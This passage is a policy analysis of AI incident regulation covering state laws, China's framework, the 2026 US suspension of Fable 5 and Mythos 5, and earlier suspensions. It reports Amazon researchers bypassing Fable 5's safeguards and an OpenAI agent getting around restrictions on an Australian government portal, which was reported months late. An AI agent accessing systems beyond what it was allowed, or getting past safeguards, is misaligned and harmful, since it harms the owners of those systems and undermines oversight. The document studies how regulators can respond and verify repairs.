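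The act gives California no power to suspend a model or approve its return. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, such as a missing report. OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity was costing more than $500,000 a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would cover about two days of that work.

New York's version sets a stricter deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final text on 27 March and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A first violation can cost a large developer $1 million, and each later one $3 million.

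A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The state can't use this clause to keep an unsafe model out of service, because the statement covers owners, addresses and contact details rather than safety, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

New York's more useful provision lets the office in charge write rules. The office may consider requiring information after a critical safety incident, and could use this to make developers report which units they have restarted and on what evidence, though it would still have no power to approve the restart.

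Illinois is the first state to mandate third-party safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires large developers to have an audit every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't tie the auditor's fee to the result.

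The audit concerns compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, so it may not examine whether a particular repair worked. A yearly audit could also come 11 months after a restart. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. State officials can obtain the auditor's report on request, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, among other things. The auditor may therefore know more about a developer's safety than the regulator does.

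### China's emergency framework

As Zhang and colleagues explain, China's general law on emergencies divides emergency management into four phases: preparing, watching for early signs, responding and recovering. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI services in guidelines that define ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

Under the guidelines, providers mainly assess their own response in the last phase. Zhang and colleagues propose adding investigations that don't assign blame, updated safety policies and regular exercises based on past incidents. These could improve the next response, but they don't require a model to pass a test before it returns to service. China requires providers of certain public generative AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, and this requirement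 could be extended to restarts.

Chinese regulators have also restricted an AI system for only some users. In early 2026, after many companies and local governments had adopted the open-source agent OpenClaw, central regulators restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. This partial restriction was practical because regulators could easily identify those organisations.

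### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a model without any law written for AI incidents. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it for cyber defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an attack.

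President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before the suspension. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that he asked for a month of access to advanced models before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The government used export controls for Fable 5, which was already public.

| Date | What the government did | Who could use the models |
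|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Barred all foreign nationals from both models | Nobody, because Anthropic suspended both for everyone |
| 26 June | Approved Mythos 5 for selected US organisations | Those organisations |
| 30 June | Lifted the controls on both models | Still only those organisations |
| 1 July | – | Fable 5 users worldwide, on Anthropic's own platforms |
| Soon after | – | Fable 5 users on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds |

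The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. A regulator that wants to restrict a system for one group should first check whether the operator can identify the people in that group.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the government's letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came just before 9:58pm, and a minute later the script received an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The order took effect immediately, but Willison still had access for more than four and a half hours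 after the letter arrived.

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts got through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

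Anthropic also promised to give government partners early access to later models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test both. It also promised to notify the government quickly of significant bypasses, provide computing power for government research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale is based on how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If the companies and the government had agreed on such a scale in May, they would at least have had shared criteria for their dispute in June.

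The return had drawbacks for users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of blocked questions about basic biology. Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 remained limited to trusted partners.

### Whether the order was proportionate

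Anthropic argues that the Amazon researchers obtained nothing dangerous from Fable 5 that they couldn't have got elsewhere. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the attack demonstration. Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it says the bypass only let through requests of that kind.

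This is a strong argument about the harm in Amazon's report, because withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little if attackers can already do the same thing with a freely available model. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. An official who saw one safeguard fail had reason to worry that others would. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the government has not published its own analysis.

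Whether a suspension is justified may change as new evidence arrives. Suppose officials initially saw a 10% chance that the bypass exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would let attackers do $1 billion of damage in a week. Suppose also that a week's suspension would cost users $30 million. The expected damage from leaving the model running for that week would be $100 million, so suspending it would be reasonable. If a few days of testing reduced the chance to 1%, the expected weekly damage would fall to $10 million, and continuing the suspension would no longer be worth the cost.

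A short precautionary stop was therefore defensible, but the published evidence doesn't justify 18 days. The order was also wrong to divide users by nationality, which had little to do with the risk because a bypass works equally well for an American. If the government had told Anthropic exactly what the problem was on the first day, the company could have started immediately on a narrower fix.

The lack of published terms for the return was a larger failing. The letter of 12 June gave no specifics, and the government and Anthropic then negotiated for two weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" when he allowed the limited return of Mythos 5. Another developer couldn't tell from that phrase which test it would have to pass. The article, which discloses a tie to Amazon's board, argues that government intervention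 should at least follow a predictable process. Anthropic also wants a predictable process, set out in binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Two earlier suspensions

Italy handled the return of ChatGPT more openly in 2023. On 30 March its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about this and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy but kept the service running elsewhere, which it could do because an operator can estimate a user's location, though not their nationality, from a network address.

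About two weeks later the Garante published its conditions. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, rely on a different legal basis for using it, let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected or deleted, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until 31 May to submit a plan for proper age verification, and until 30 September to put it in place. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, while the Garante's wider investigation continued.

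The Garante kept the suspension to about a month by separating the conditions for the service's return from duties with later deadlines. It could check many of the early conditions by opening the website and looking for a notice or an objection form. Checking whether the model still produced false statements about people would have been much harder. A risk of this method is that the operator has less reason to hurry with the remaining work once the service is back, so the regulator must be willing to suspend it again.

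California's dispute with Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was about whether the company had given the regulator a full account of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to operate cars without a driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed it a video that ended when the car initially stopped, and the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video in meetings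 with regulators, but that poor internet connections probably interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

According to the law firm, Cruise may not have intended to deceive the DMV, but the result was much the same as if it had. If the DMV had asked on the first day for a copy of every recording from the car, it wouldn't have mattered how well a video played or what anyone said about it. AI regulators should ask for a copy of all the logs on the first day, and use the company's summary as a guide to the raw records rather than a substitute for them.

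The suspension was partial, since Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver. The DMV set requirements for restoring the other permits but no deadline for its own decision. In 2024 Cruise started with human-driven cars in Phoenix, then let the software drive under human supervision, and later planned the same sequence for a few cars in two Californian cities. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, before Cruise regained its driverless permits in California. Cruise's caution was sensible, but returning in stages produces evidence slowly, and a company may run out of money or give up before it has enough.

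### What self-reporting leaves out

Even a regulator with all four powers can't use them on an incident it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, but OpenAI didn't notify the authorities until September. For a report to reach them, the operator had to notice the activity, recognise it as an incident and tell the country it concerned.

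The American state laws would probably not have required a report. Bypassing the restrictions on a statistics website doesn't cause deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the agent didn't necessarily deceive its developer. If a report had been due, it would have gone to officials in California, who have no duty under SB 53 to tell Australia.

A faster deadline wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. Suppose a company with poor monitoring finds a June incident on 20 September and reports it on 22 September. It would have met even a 72-hour deadline. A company with better monitoring that found the incident in June but spent a week confirming it could be in breach. Regulators should therefore ask when the activity happened and when the operator's systems first recorded a sign of it. A long gap between those dates would be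 a reason to examine the monitoring.

Employees can fill some of the gaps. California's law protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. It might not have protected someone who knew about the Medicare portal, because that incident may not have fit either description. Requiring operators to notify the owner of any system their agents enter without permission would address such cases more directly.

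### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it morally binding.

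The accord gives regulators none of the four powers. A company that dismissed its auditor the week before a restart would break a promise to the president but would not violate any law. OpenAI, for example, already had a board committee that oversees safety decisions.

The accord could still help in two ways. If an external auditor follows a company's work throughout the year, someone outside management will already know the systems when an incident happens. A public promise can also gain some legal force through other laws. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord's controls could be liable if the claim concerned such a risk. Neither benefit is certain, and both depend on what the auditor may examine and whom it may tell.

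### Evidence a regulator can check itself

After an incident, the regulator can test many of the operator's claims without relying on the operator's conclusions.

| The operator's claim | How the regulator can check it | What it still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| The model is out of service | Send requests from its own accounts on every platform | Whether staff still use the model internally |
| The repair works | Repeat the original fault, with variations, on the old and new versions | Whether the model has other faults |
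| The records are complete | Pick entries from someone else's logs and ask for the matching records | What neither set of logs recorded |
| Nobody else was affected | Give technical indicators to likely victims and ask them to search | What happened to organisations without good logs |
| The restored unit is the one that passed the tests | Use remote attestation, and inspect the servers | Whether other copies are running elsewhere |

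Regulators can easily check whether a model has been withdrawn. Willison used a short script and an ordinary account to time the end of his access to Fable 5 to within about a minute. A regulator could run the same script from several countries and on each cloud platform for as long as an order lasts.

Testing a repair takes more skill, but it doesn't always take many attempts. To check Anthropic's claim that its classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, CAISI could make 300 independent attempts. If none got through, it could exclude a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Testers should also try variations and run each attack on the version from before the repair for comparison, so the regulator needs access to both versions.

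To check whether records are complete, the regulator needs a second source. Suppose a cloud provider keeps its own log of connections from the supply company's cells. The regulator picks 60 connections at random from that log and asks the company for its records of the agent activity behind each one. If the company has lost or withheld 5% of its records, there is about a 95% chance that it will be unable to produce records for at least one of the 60. The company must not know in advance which connections the regulator will choose.

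An outside evaluator can do much of this work, but the regulator should set the scope and receive the unredacted findings. In METR and Redwood's pilot review, OpenAI decided what the public version had to leave out, and a regulator that sees only such a version knows little more than a customer does.

These checks need records that may disappear within days, and the operator's engineers will be eager to rebuild their systems. As soon as the regulator hears of the incident, it should therefore order the operator to preserve its logs, the affected model and a copy of the model's settings. The operator can still isolate the system at once, and can restart from clean copies while the originals stay in storage.
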